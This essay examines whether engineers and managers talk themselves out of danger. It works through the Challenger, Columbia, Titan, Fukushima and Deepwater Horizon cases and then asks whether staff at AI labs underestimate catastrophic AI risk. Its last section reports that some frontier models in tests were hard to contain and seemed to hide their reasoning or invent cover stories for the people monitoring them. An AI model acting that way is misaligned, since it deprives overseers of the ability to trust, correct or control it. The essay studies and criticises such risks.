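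Shifting the burden of proof can reverse a decision without changing anybody's estimate of the risk. Suppose Lund thought that the chance of a failed seal could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. He couldn't show that it was below 2%, so the shuttle would stay on the ground if he had to prove to that standard that launching was safe. He also couldn't show that it was above 20%, so the shuttle would fly if he had to prove to that standard that launching was unsafe. So his reversal is poor evidence that he had talked himself into feeling safe.

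Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the conference, according to the Presidential Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about Thiokol's objections, so their confidence needs no psychological explanation.

### Foam on Columbia

Columbia's crew died on February 1, 2003, because a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had broken the heat shield on the left wing during launch 16 days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight, although the design rules did not allow it. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance issue. In October 2002, a large piece hit a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. Managers chose not to class it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required a more formal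 response, and kept launching.

The managers' long record of harmless foam strikes was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Benjamin and colleagues report that a change in the late 1990s in how NASA applied foam to the tank increased the number of strikes and raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80%. Managers who counted every safe flight since 1981 were including many from before that change, when the risk was lower.

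During Columbia's flight, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which others had developed from tests with small projectiles. One of the engineers' slides listed the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone right through the heat-shield tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because the model had overestimated the damage from small pieces. Nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece this large.

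The engineers also wanted military cameras to photograph the wing. The board counted three requests for images, and managers pursued none of them to the end. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped one after finding no one who would state a formal requirement for it. The engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. The board noted that these engineers, like Thiokol's 17 years before, had to prove the shuttle unsafe.

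Ham told a meeting that the foam was not really a factor during the flight because there was not much anyone could do about it. Wayne Hale, another shuttle manager, wrote in 2013 that the director of mission operations had told him much the same and added that it was probably better not to know and that the crew would rather not know either. This is the closest anyone in either accident came to describing self-reassurance. It resembles the behavior of Bénabou's engineers who put off a test, and the avoidance of frightening subjects that Witte predicted in people who feel helpless. But Hale was recalling a private conversation ten years later, and the director was mainly concerned with sparing the crew. The board thought a rescue by Atlantis might have been possible if NASA had recognized the damage early, so the sense of helplessness was partly mistaken.

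Ham's emails suggest she was uneasy about the foam. In one, she called NASA's earlier justification for flying after the Atlantis strike "lousy." The board thought she was worried mainly about how the foam would affect the schedule of later flights.

### How people learn from a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but didn't, partly by luck. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), tested whether people treat near misses as warnings. They asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the position of the sun happened to save the mission. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. People rated the manager about as highly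 after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure, although he had made the same decisions each time.

In another of their experiments, people controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through bad weather or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even when everyone had the same information about the odds of damage. They also felt the risk was lower.

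A safe flight is only weak evidence that the next will be safe. If the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA still had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was nearly 100%. The 24 successes were thus only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under a risk of 1 in 100.

Damage to an O-ring should have raised the estimate of risk far more than a safe return lowered it. Suppose that gas damages a ring on 1 flight in 20 if the joint is sound and on half of all flights if it is flawed, and that damage destroys the shuttle 1 time in 100 if the joint is flawed but never if it is sound. An engineer who thinks the joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed sees a shuttle return with a damaged ring. Damage is ten times as likely with a flawed joint, and a safe return after damage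 is 0.99 times as likely, so she should now put the odds that the joint is flawed at 9.9 to 1, even though the crew returned safely.

NASA learned little from having been lucky. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after major events such as the two accidents.

Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers had no reason to be frightened, since no real spacecraft was at stake. The results support the idea that the normalization of deviance can happen without any wish for comfort. In later work on hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague found that people became more cautious when a near miss reminded them how close the disaster had come. Boisjoly saw the blackened grease behind a ring as a sign that the seal had almost failed, while his managers saw only that it had held.

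### Fear, routine and the schedule

Most of the fear on record at Thiokol came from people who wanted to stop the launch. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly criticized the company for choosing "to fly without fear of failure" and warned of a loss of life. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA that he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Fear of disaster and fear of blame both accompanied caution, as anxiety did among the firefighters in Garrett and Sharot's study.

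Lund and Mason, by contrast, recalled the final discussion as unemotional. They may have been calm, or unwilling to describe their feelings in public after seven deaths. Their own lives weren't at risk, so guilt would have been a likelier motive than dread. The head of the astronaut office said that nobody he knew had known about the seal, so the astronauts had no bad news about it to deny. Denial also didn't spread from Thiokol's managers to its engineers, who still opposed the launch after their bosses had approved it.

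Vaughan's explanation fits much of this. According to Jones's summary, she concluded that managers had made a mistake rather than committed misconduct. Mulloy had formally barred launches because of the damaged rings, then waived the bar six times in a row before Challenger. A waiver was an official procedure with its own risk assessment, and the people who used it believed they were following the rules, although the repeated waivers look reckless. They still defended their reasoning after the accident.

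Routine can't explain how the problem began. In 1977, before any shuttle had flown, a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load when it should have closed. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would matter much and scheduled no further tests of it. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable. Thiokol's explaining away of this first piece of bad news is consistent with self-reassurance, but a redesign would also have cost money, and engineers often trust their own calculations over one surprising test. By 1986 the two organizations had switched positions, with Thiokol's engineers warning of the danger and Marshall's managers resisting the warnings.

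Boisjoly and his colleagues grew more worried as damage accumulated, even though the flights kept succeeding. Slides for a NASA safety course (NASA, 2021) show that a program to fix the erosion began in mid-1984 and that steel for a new joint was on order by July 1985. The managers who ordered new parts recognized the problem but decided that they could safely keep flying until the parts were ready, which also kept the shuttle on schedule.

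Feynman thought the schedule had eroded the standards. When engineers couldn't meet strict criteria in time, officials relaxed the criteria, "often with apparently logical arguments." In 1983, for example, NASA waived its rule that a critical part must have a backup. The rule would have affected a launch due days later. Two officials told the Commission that NASA did this so the shuttle could fly, but the man who signed the waiver denied it. Mason said that NASA's remarks on the night before the Challenger launch had made little difference to him, but Boisjoly, who was in the same room, thought the managers were under heavy pressure.

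Schedule pressure and routine can together explain the decision to launch, even if no one was afraid. The claim that success was "necessarily" close to certain is better evidence of wishful thinking than the launch decision is, but the most likely motive for it was to help the program survive.

The shuttle's software is a useful comparison because its programmers worked for the same program and their mistakes could also have killed a crew. Feynman found no sign that they were gradually fooling themselves. A separate group tested each new version the way a hostile customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious, even though nobody had been in danger. The software team's job was easier in one respect, because it could find faults in a simulator, while Thiokol often learned about a damaged ring only after a crew had flown with it. Even so, some managers had recently suggested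 cutting back the software tests, arguing that they were no longer necessary so late in the shuttle's history.

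## Do other engineering failures show the same pattern?

The cynical explanation is that builders know their technology is dangerous and sell it anyway. Builders who exposed themselves to their own technology are a better test of this than Challenger, because none of the managers who approved its launch flew on the shuttle. Thomas Midgley breathed the fumes of his lead compound in front of reporters, and Stockton Rush died in his own submersible.

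### Builders who took the risk themselves

Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in December 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the rattle of fuel igniting too abruptly. Working with the compound poisoned him. Johnson (2023) recounts that in early 1923, because of his lungs, he declined an invitation to collect an award, and joked to a friend that the cure was to find a golf course in Florida. In October 1924, after five workers at a New Jersey refinery had died from the compound, he washed his hands in it at a press conference and inhaled the vapor for a minute.

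This stunt is weak evidence that Midgley thought leaded gasoline was safe. He had recovered from a year of exposure, so another minute probably didn't frighten him, and he had a product to sell. The public faced a different hazard, traces of lead in the air of every street for decades. Midgley told the surgeon general in December 1922 that an average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had measured it. Self-reassurance would produce a hopeful guess like this, but so would a wish for profit. Johnson points out that Midgley and his boss, Charles Kettering, knew that ethanol also reduced knock but couldn't patent it.

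In 1930 Midgley demonstrated his other famous invention, the refrigerant Freon, by inhaling it in front of an audience of chemists and blowing out a candle with it. He was right that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. Chemists discovered only in the mid-1970s that such gases could destroy the ozone layer, after a new detector had revealed how much of them was in the atmosphere. Midgley had no bad news about Freon to explain away, as he did with lead, which had made him ill and killed workers, yet he was just as confident and the harm was also global. So a confident inventor and a terrible outcome aren't enough to show that anyone was in denial. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on AI, nevertheless lists him among scientists who deluded themselves, based on his work with lead.

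Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, died with four other people on June 18, 2023, when the carbon-fiber hull of his submersible Titan imploded on the way to the wreck of the Titanic. According to a 2018 transcript in the BBC's *Boss of Titan sub firm said*, he told his staff that he had "no desire to die" and that diving in Titan was one of the safest things he would ever do. That December he dived alone to 3,939 meters in the first version of the hull. The dive is much better evidence that he meant what he said than Midgley's minute of inhaling vapor, because a failure at that depth would have killed Rush instantly.

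Rush was answering David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, who objected to testing the hull with people inside. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush fired Lochridge, who complained to the federal workplace safety agency. OceanGate then sued Lochridge, and he dropped the complaint after ten months because the agency had still not begun to investigate. Lochridge did not think Rush was lying about the danger. In an email quoted by Fortune (2024), he worried that Rush would kill himself and others "in the quest to boost his ego." Lochridge was describing motivated reasoning, but with pride as the motive rather than relief from fear.

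More than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter in 2018 urging Rush to follow industry practice. A warning the next year should have been harder for him to dismiss as timidity, because it came from Karl Stanley, who ran his own deep-diving submarine. Stanley rode in Titan in April 2019 and heard cracks like gunshots from one part of the hull. In an email published in *Extracted Emails Mr. Stanley in exchanges with Mr. Rush, OceanGate* (2019), he reminded Rush that they were "like minded" about how far to push things. He thought the noises came from a worsening defect and asked what result would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data, but named no such result.

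Six weeks after Stanley's dive, a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long in the hull. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks, and gave up the hull only after pressure tests confirmed that it was unsound. OceanGate told its customers that the season's trips were off because of a problem with the support ship. Rush also fired the engineering director who had refused to approve the trips, reportedly telling him that somebody had to take the blame. The deception of customers shows that Rush could sincerely believe in his submersible and still hide evidence that other people might have interpreted differently.

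### The bang on Dive 80

For the second hull, OceanGate built two one-third-scale models. They failed at pressures equal to depths of 3,000 and 3,300 meters, short of the Titanic's depth of about 3,800. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, OceanGate and a contractor blamed severe waviness in the fiber layers, which the models' small diameter had made worse. That was a reasonable objection, but it left the company without a valid test. OceanGate then switched to a different method of making the hull without building a scale model by that method. The full-size hull passed four pressure tests at Titanic depth or deeper, but normal practice would have been hundreds or even thousands.

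As Titan surfaced from its 80th dive, on July 15, 2022, everyone inside heard a loud bang. Rush, who had not been aboard, decided that the hull had probably shifted in its frame and ordered no further inspection. When a contractor passed on the passengers' worries, a director told her she lacked "an explorer mindset," and OceanGate sent her home early.

Sensors had recorded the bang and a sudden change in strain, the amount by which the hull deforms under pressure. OceanGate's engineering director noticed the change and told Rush, but the company plotted strain against time, which obscured what the change meant. When investigators plotted strain against depth, they saw that it had risen in a straight line on earlier dives, but that after Dive 80 it no longer did so in the first 500 meters of depth. The Coast Guard concluded that layers of the hull had separated. The Canadian investigators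 agree that the readings may indicate damage but say nobody can tell whether the bang caused it, because OceanGate never inspected the hull properly. The NTSB (2025), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, also listed the company's flawed analysis of this data as a safety issue.

By 2022 few people at OceanGate could have interpreted the readings. The engineers and mariners who knew most had quit or lost their jobs, some of them after raising concerns. Rush's explanation of the bang may therefore have been an honest mistake that nobody was left to correct, but he had helped cause this lack of expertise by getting rid of people who disagreed with him.

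Rush also relied on an alarm. Microphones on the hull were supposed to pick up breaking fibers, and he told people they would give ample warning. Surfacing from the depth of the Titanic and letting people out would take at least three and a half hours, and no test had shown that the alarm would sound that early. Three of the eight sensors were probably not working. Believing in the alarm made it easier to keep diving with a noisy hull, since any noise below the alarm level could count as a sign that the hull was still safe.

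The Coast Guard attributes the decision to keep diving to money, operational demands and overconfidence. OceanGate had spent its passengers' payments on running costs and in 2023 asked employees to go without pay for a time. The Canadian investigators add that groupthink and confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits existing beliefs, probably played a part. Neither account includes evidence that Rush was afraid. In July 2021, with Titan near the Titanic and its weights jammed, he proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours instead of dropping a weight tray he had no spare for. He may have been suppressing his fear, as Dejours thought the construction workers did, but a man with very little fear would have behaved the same way. There is evidence that other insiders were afraid. According to Fortune (2024), for example, the engineering director told the Coast Guard's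 hearing that he had refused to pilot Titan.

### Organizations that ruled out an accident

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that a major cause was a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was unthinkable. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, held this assumption, and regulators did not challenge it. In the early 1990s, Japan's nuclear safety commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, and it asked the operators to explain why they didn't need to. A parliamentary inquiry uncovered the request in 2012.

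TEPCO gave an unusually frank account of its motives that October. It said it could have prepared better, but had feared that new protections against a severe accident would make local people think the existing plant was unsafe, and would help opponents in court. The company had promised absolute safety, so it couldn't add a safeguard without seeming to break that promise. Its fear of public alarm and lawsuits, rather than of a meltdown, gave it a reason to say that an accident couldn't happen, whether or not its engineers believed it.

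Some other engineering failures evidently show the same self-reassurance, including the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster. In 2008, staff at TEPCO, the plant's operator, calculated that an offshore earthquake could send a wave of up to 15.7 meters at the plant, where the main buildings stood 10 meters above the sea. Managers doubted the earthquake forecast behind the figure and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method, which delayed any decision about a seawall. One of those managers, Masao Yoshida, took charge of the plant in 2010 and was there when the tsunami struck. His move suggests that he didn't expect such a wave, although he may only have thought that it wouldn't come during his few years there.

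Japanese courts still disagree about whether the managers should have acted. Three former executives were acquitted of criminal negligence because the courts found they could not have been expected to foresee the disaster. In 2022 a different court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent it, and in 2025 a higher court reversed that order. If judges with years to study the documents can't agree on how convincing the 2008 calculation was, the managers' doubts about it are poor evidence of denial. The long refusal to plan for a loss of power is better evidence, because it didn't depend on any disputed forecast.

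On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to leave an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico that it had sealed with cement. To check the seal, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well and watched whether it stayed down. The pressure kept rising again and reached 1,400 pounds per square inch on the drill pipe, which meant that oil or gas was probably getting in.

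Jason Anderson, a senior member of the drilling crew, said he had seen this kind of pressure before and attributed it to a "bladder effect," in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal presses on the fluid below. The crew repeated the test on a smaller pipe, the kill line, and saw no flow for 30 minutes. They accepted this result even though the drill pipe still showed 1,400 pounds per square inch and the two readings should have matched. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people, including Anderson. The presidential commission on the spill found that the bladder effect could not have produced the reading.

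Of these cases, this one looks most like Engelmann's experiments. The evidence was ambiguous, one interpretation was frightening, and people whose lives depended on the answer chose the harmless interpretation. But they were not helpless, since they could have pumped in more cement. Their employers' money was also at stake, because the well was about six weeks behind schedule. Confirmation bias would also have led people who expected a good seal to keep testing until they got a reading that confirmed it.

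Ignorance may explain even more, because neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test. Four months earlier, a crew in the North Sea, on another rig owned by the same company, Transocean, had passed a similar test and then narrowly stopped a blowout. Transocean prepared a presentation on this near miss, from which the Deepwater Horizon's crew would have learned that a well can pass this test and still leak. The commission found no sign that the presentation reached them.

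### Insiders who took a frightening possibility seriously

In 1942, during early work on the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the explosion could set off nuclear fusion in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleagues had strong motives to ignore the question, since they were racing Germany and such a fire would have killed everyone they loved, but they calculated whether it could happen. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it impossible, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote up a full analysis in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

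Burning air would spread the reaction only if it gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. The physicists therefore worked out, for each temperature, the ratio

S = energy lost / energy gained,

and asked whether S could fall below 1. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that made the danger look worse. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible. Even so, S never fell below about 1.6. It came that low only at around 100 billion degrees, which would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. The plutonium core of the bomb they tested in July 1945 was about nine centimeters across. A further kind of energy loss, which they had left out of the ratio, made the margin wider still.

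Exaggerating the danger at every uncertain step is a good defense against wishful thinking, because it leaves little room for hopeful assumptions. The physicists still wanted more work done, since the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Johnson quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that later physicists, with computers and a better understanding of fusion, have confirmed that ignition is impossible.

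Popular accounts make the decision look far more reckless. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The analysis contains no such probability, and Bethe rejected the story. In the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, the physicist tells a general just before the test that the chance of destroying the world is "near zero." Enrico Fermi did offer bets that morning on whether the bomb would ignite the air, but he was joking. The full analysis is dated a year after the test, so it remains uncertain how thorough the calculations were when the bomb went off.

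The same laboratory was less careful about a smaller danger. In 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb that it expected to yield about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This time nobody had assumed the worst value for the unknown quantity. Perhaps people check more carefully for an error that could end the world, in which case fear improved the physicists' judgment about whether air would burn. But that question was also much easier to think of than the lithium reaction.

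William LeMessurier had more personal reasons to ignore a danger. He was the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center, a 59-story tower in New York that stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, a year after it opened, a student's question led him to recalculate the effect of winds striking the corners. He found that these winds raised the force in some braces by 40%. He also learned that the builders had bolted the joints he had meant them to weld. By his estimate, a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would hit about once in 55 years, or once in 16 if a power cut disabled the device that steadied the building. Even the lower risk amounts to a 60% chance of collapse within 50 years.

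LeMessurier told the *New Yorker* in 1995 that he had considered staying silent and even suicide. Instead he told the owners about the weak joints, and welders spent the following months reinforcing them at night. His guilt and dread led to action, as Witte's theory predicts when a frightened person has a workable remedy. LeMessurier had one because he could draw the repair himself and the owners could pay for it.

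One problem with LeMessurier's story is that he is its main witness. Diane Hartley, who asked his firm about winds at the tower's corners when she was a Princeton student, recalls that an engineer there assured her the tower was safe. If she is right, the firm's first response was to reassure. The owners and engineers also told the public in 1978 that there was no danger, and the public didn't learn the truth for 17 years. The architecture professor Eugene Kremer criticized LeMessurier in 2002 for his part in this.

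The danger may have been smaller than LeMessurier thought. In 2019 researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology modeled a tower of the same shape and found that winds hitting its faces, which engineers had always allowed for, strained it more than winds hitting its corners. If so, he may have overestimated the risk because he was frightened, as people did in Lerner's study of terrorism, or he may have made the best calculation he could with the wind data available in 1978.

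### Why disasters are poor evidence

Anyone who studies Titan already knows that the bang mattered. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of this second group, 57% judged the city negligent, even though the instructions warned against hindsight. Accident investigators face the same difficulty, and they have more details that could mislead them.

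*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hazards behind disasters such as Fukushima and Challenger were well known beforehand, and that organizations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Those reasons are an alternative explanation to self-reassurance, and Titan and Fukushima offer plenty of support for them. But hindsight tends to make hazards seem better known than they were. The paper also advises readers to assume that the people running a system acted in good faith on the information they had, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they ignored a known hazard.

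Selection is a separate problem, which remains even if investigators have perfect judgment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 risky projects end in disaster, and investigators find that somebody explained away a warning in 9 of those 10. If people also explained away a warning in 90% of the other 990 projects, doing so made no difference to the risk. But if they did so in only 30% of the others, then 9 of the 306 projects where somebody explained away a warning ended in disaster, compared with 1 of the remaining 694. The risk was then about 20 times as high in the projects where somebody explained away a warning. Investigators can't tell which case is true by studying only the disasters. They also need to know how often people explained away warnings in the projects that didn't end in disaster.

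Stanley's career is an example of what is missing. In his email to Rush, he called himself an expert in judging the risks of one-off deep-sea vehicles that nobody could certify. His own submarine had always brought him back, so no coast guard has investigated the noises he decided to live with. Another useful comparison is the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the center of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. Its builders had put it 14.8 meters above the sea. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a meter, and the wave reached about 13 meters. People now rightly praise the builders' foresight, but if the wave had been two meters higher, an inquiry would probably have asked why they had been so sure that 14.8 meters was enough.

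A fair comparison would start with a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would end. Researchers would record the warnings each team received and how the team interpreted them at the time, then ask engineers who didn't know the outcome which warnings deserved action. This could show whether explaining away warnings leads to accidents. To find out whether fear causes people to explain warnings away, researchers could compare a crew on a rig with similarly paid engineers on shore who read the same gauges.

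Offshore wells would suit such a study because crews have tested thousands of them and the pressure records show what the crews saw. Deep-sea submersibles with carbon-fiber hulls would be unsuitable because there is nothing to compare Titan with. The Canadian investigators found no other vessel like it that carried people.

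## Do people at AI labs underestimate the danger of what they build?

Advanced AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can look back and ask who explained away the warnings. But the people building it have said a lot about the danger, much of it alarming. In an interview that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at between 10% and 25%. Amodei clearly acknowledges the danger, but he could still be underestimating it or his own part in it.

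### The argument that they do

Yudkowsky and Soares think that Amodei's figure is far too low, and that racing to build machines vastly smarter than people probably has much more than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. They suggest that AI developers do it anyway because they have become used to the risk, commit the planning fallacy, get attached to their favorite solutions and talk about the danger without feeling it, and not mainly out of greed. They admit that some of this is guesswork.

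The argument that AI researchers have grown used to risk starts with a comparison to bridges. Engineers usually aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously within fifty years. Amodei's lowest figure is 10,000 times higher, and the risk is to everyone alive. Yet AI researchers casually discuss such numbers, which they call "p(doom)". Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to anesthetists. For more than two decades from the 1950s, between 1 and 10 in every 10,000 anesthetists' patients died. Simple monitoring standards later cut the rate about a hundredfold.

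The anesthetists are a good example of people tolerating a risk they hadn't underestimated. They had studied their patients' death rate extensively but wrongly thought it couldn't go much lower. An AI researcher who puts the risk at 10% and carries on as usual may likewise have a reasonable estimate of the danger but an appalling tolerance for it.

Working at a lab may even make people take the more extreme possibilities more seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including seven at frontier labs and four who had left one. One of the four who had left said that people inside the labs remember arguments from two and four years earlier that progress would not be rapid, and have watched those arguments turn out to be false.

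To illustrate the planning fallacy, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge. When engineers write to him about specific faults in his plan, he replies that there is at most a 20% chance of trouble. He has no experience to base that number on, and nobody has the experience to estimate the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an estimate made without data can be too high as well as too low. The students Buehler studied were a clearer case of the fallacy, because they knew their earlier work had run late and ignored it.

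At least one senior employee sounds nothing like the contractor. Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His account supports Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that the labs lack a plan, but it hardly suggests that he has fooled himself into thinking they have one.

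As an example of attachment to a favorite solution, they cite Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then insisted, despite the evidence, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. The most likely equivalent at the labs is the hope that powerful AI will work out how to make its successors safe, which Nolan reports at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This hope is very convenient because it turns building the next model into a contribution to safety, but it may also be correct. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed it in a blog post in which he also called the race towards self-improving AI risky and supported binding rules to slow it. People attached to a solution don't usually ask for more time in case it fails. A better sign of attachment would be refusing to name any result that would count against the idea, as Rush did when Stanley asked what would make him stop diving.

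The last part of the argument is the hardest to test. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in this, and conclude that people who talk this way don't really expect their friends and children to die. They may be right about Altman's remark. But a calm tone is poor evidence of disbelief, since Dejours's construction workers also joked about dangers that, in his view, terrified them.

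This explanation also competes with self-reassurance. Developers who have never felt the danger have no fear to relieve, so their optimism must come from somewhere else. Both explanations can apply to the same developers only if those developers once felt afraid and then found a way to stop.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but then realized that it was happening whether he took part or not. He thought the result would most likely be good, and had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. He seems to have decided to take part because he believed he couldn't prevent the danger, which didn't require him to believe that it was small.

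### How researchers justify the work

The journalist Jasmine Sun has heard similar reasoning from people with much less power. She told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that she had interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each, about how hopeful they were about AI. Some were friends and some were strangers. When she asked what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare for the future, almost everyone said they had no idea. Most expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, and it wasn't unusual for a researcher to see a roughly 10% chance that it would kill everybody.

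Sun said that she probably wouldn't build a technology if she believed those things about it, so she asked the researchers why they were building it. The more common answer was the size of the benefits: an end to disease, very cheap goods and freedom from dull work. Someone who gives this answer accepts the risk for the sake of a better world. They may exaggerate the benefits without lowering their estimate of the danger.

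Others said that if they didn't build it, someone else would. This doesn't change their estimate of the danger either, but it removes most of the guilt. Some added that they could make the technology safer by being involved, which does lower the estimate, but only for a world in which they take part. Many also wanted a financial stake in the future. Shares in an AI company might protect a researcher from losing her livelihood to AI but not from extinction, so this reason suggests that people take the threat to jobs more seriously than the threat of extinction, or at least find it easier to act on.

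A few influential people in the field, though not a majority at the labs, told Sun that they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge. One was more worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be running things. He would barely count the loss of human control as a harm, so he has no need to believe it is unlikely.

These answers suggest that researchers may be reassuring themselves about the effect of their own work, which a question about "p(doom)" doesn't measure. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if her lab drops out of the race and 18% if it stays in, because her lab is more careful than its rivals. On those numbers she should keep working. But if the lab's presence actually speeds up the race and raises the chance to 22%, she should leave. She could be almost exactly right about the overall danger and still deceive herself about the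 few percentage points that determine whether her work does good or harm. The evidence on those points is ambiguous, which leaves room for wishful thinking.

Yudkowsky and Soares have some evidence that such reasons are rationalizations. Engineers now tell worried parents that China will build superintelligence if American companies don't, but people gave a different reason when OpenAI began in 2015. People who give a new reason for an old decision may be defending it more than explaining it. But competition has become much more intense since then, so a reason that would have been weak in 2015 could be a good one now.

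Sun's account is first-hand but informal. She gives no counts, and her acquaintances in San Francisco may not be typical of lab staff. When her interviewer asked whether the researchers felt guilty or worried, she mostly described their reasons rather than their feelings. The fear she does report draws people towards the labs. Young workers told her they wanted lab jobs because they were afraid of being trapped in a "permanent underclass" when AI took over most work. A friend at Berkeley said about half of her group of doctoral students had decided to graduate early to join a lab. Sun thinks most people who talk about a "permanent underclass" are half joking, but the students who graduate early evidently believe some of it.

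### Employees who are more worried than their bosses

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a good deal of alarm at both companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with their internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. In tests, these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some seemed to hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

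Several employees also said that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared that their bosses would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the hardest safety work is still ahead, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

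This resembles NASA, where managers thought the shuttle was a thousand times safer than their engineers did. But nobody has published comparable risk estimates from AI executives and their staff, and one Anthropic employee describes the reverse pattern. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both accounts could be accurate. Senior researchers may be more worried than both their junior colleagues and the executives above them, or Marks may have been talking about extinction and Mills's sources about the model their company wanted to release.

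The two companies may differ as well. Marks was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month after working on training methods at both firms. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns after warning AI race could* quotes Coxon as writing that "many" people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but raced anyway because they trusted no one else to act responsibly. If he is right, underestimating the danger is at most part of the problem at OpenAI and hardly the problem at Anthropic, but his is only one account, and he had just quit.

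Some executives have also publicly acknowledged the danger. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among those who signed. Signing required little sacrifice, because the letter was a request for tools that might be needed later and committed no company to slow down. Their signatures are reasonable evidence that they recognize the danger, but much weaker evidence that they would give anything up to avoid it.

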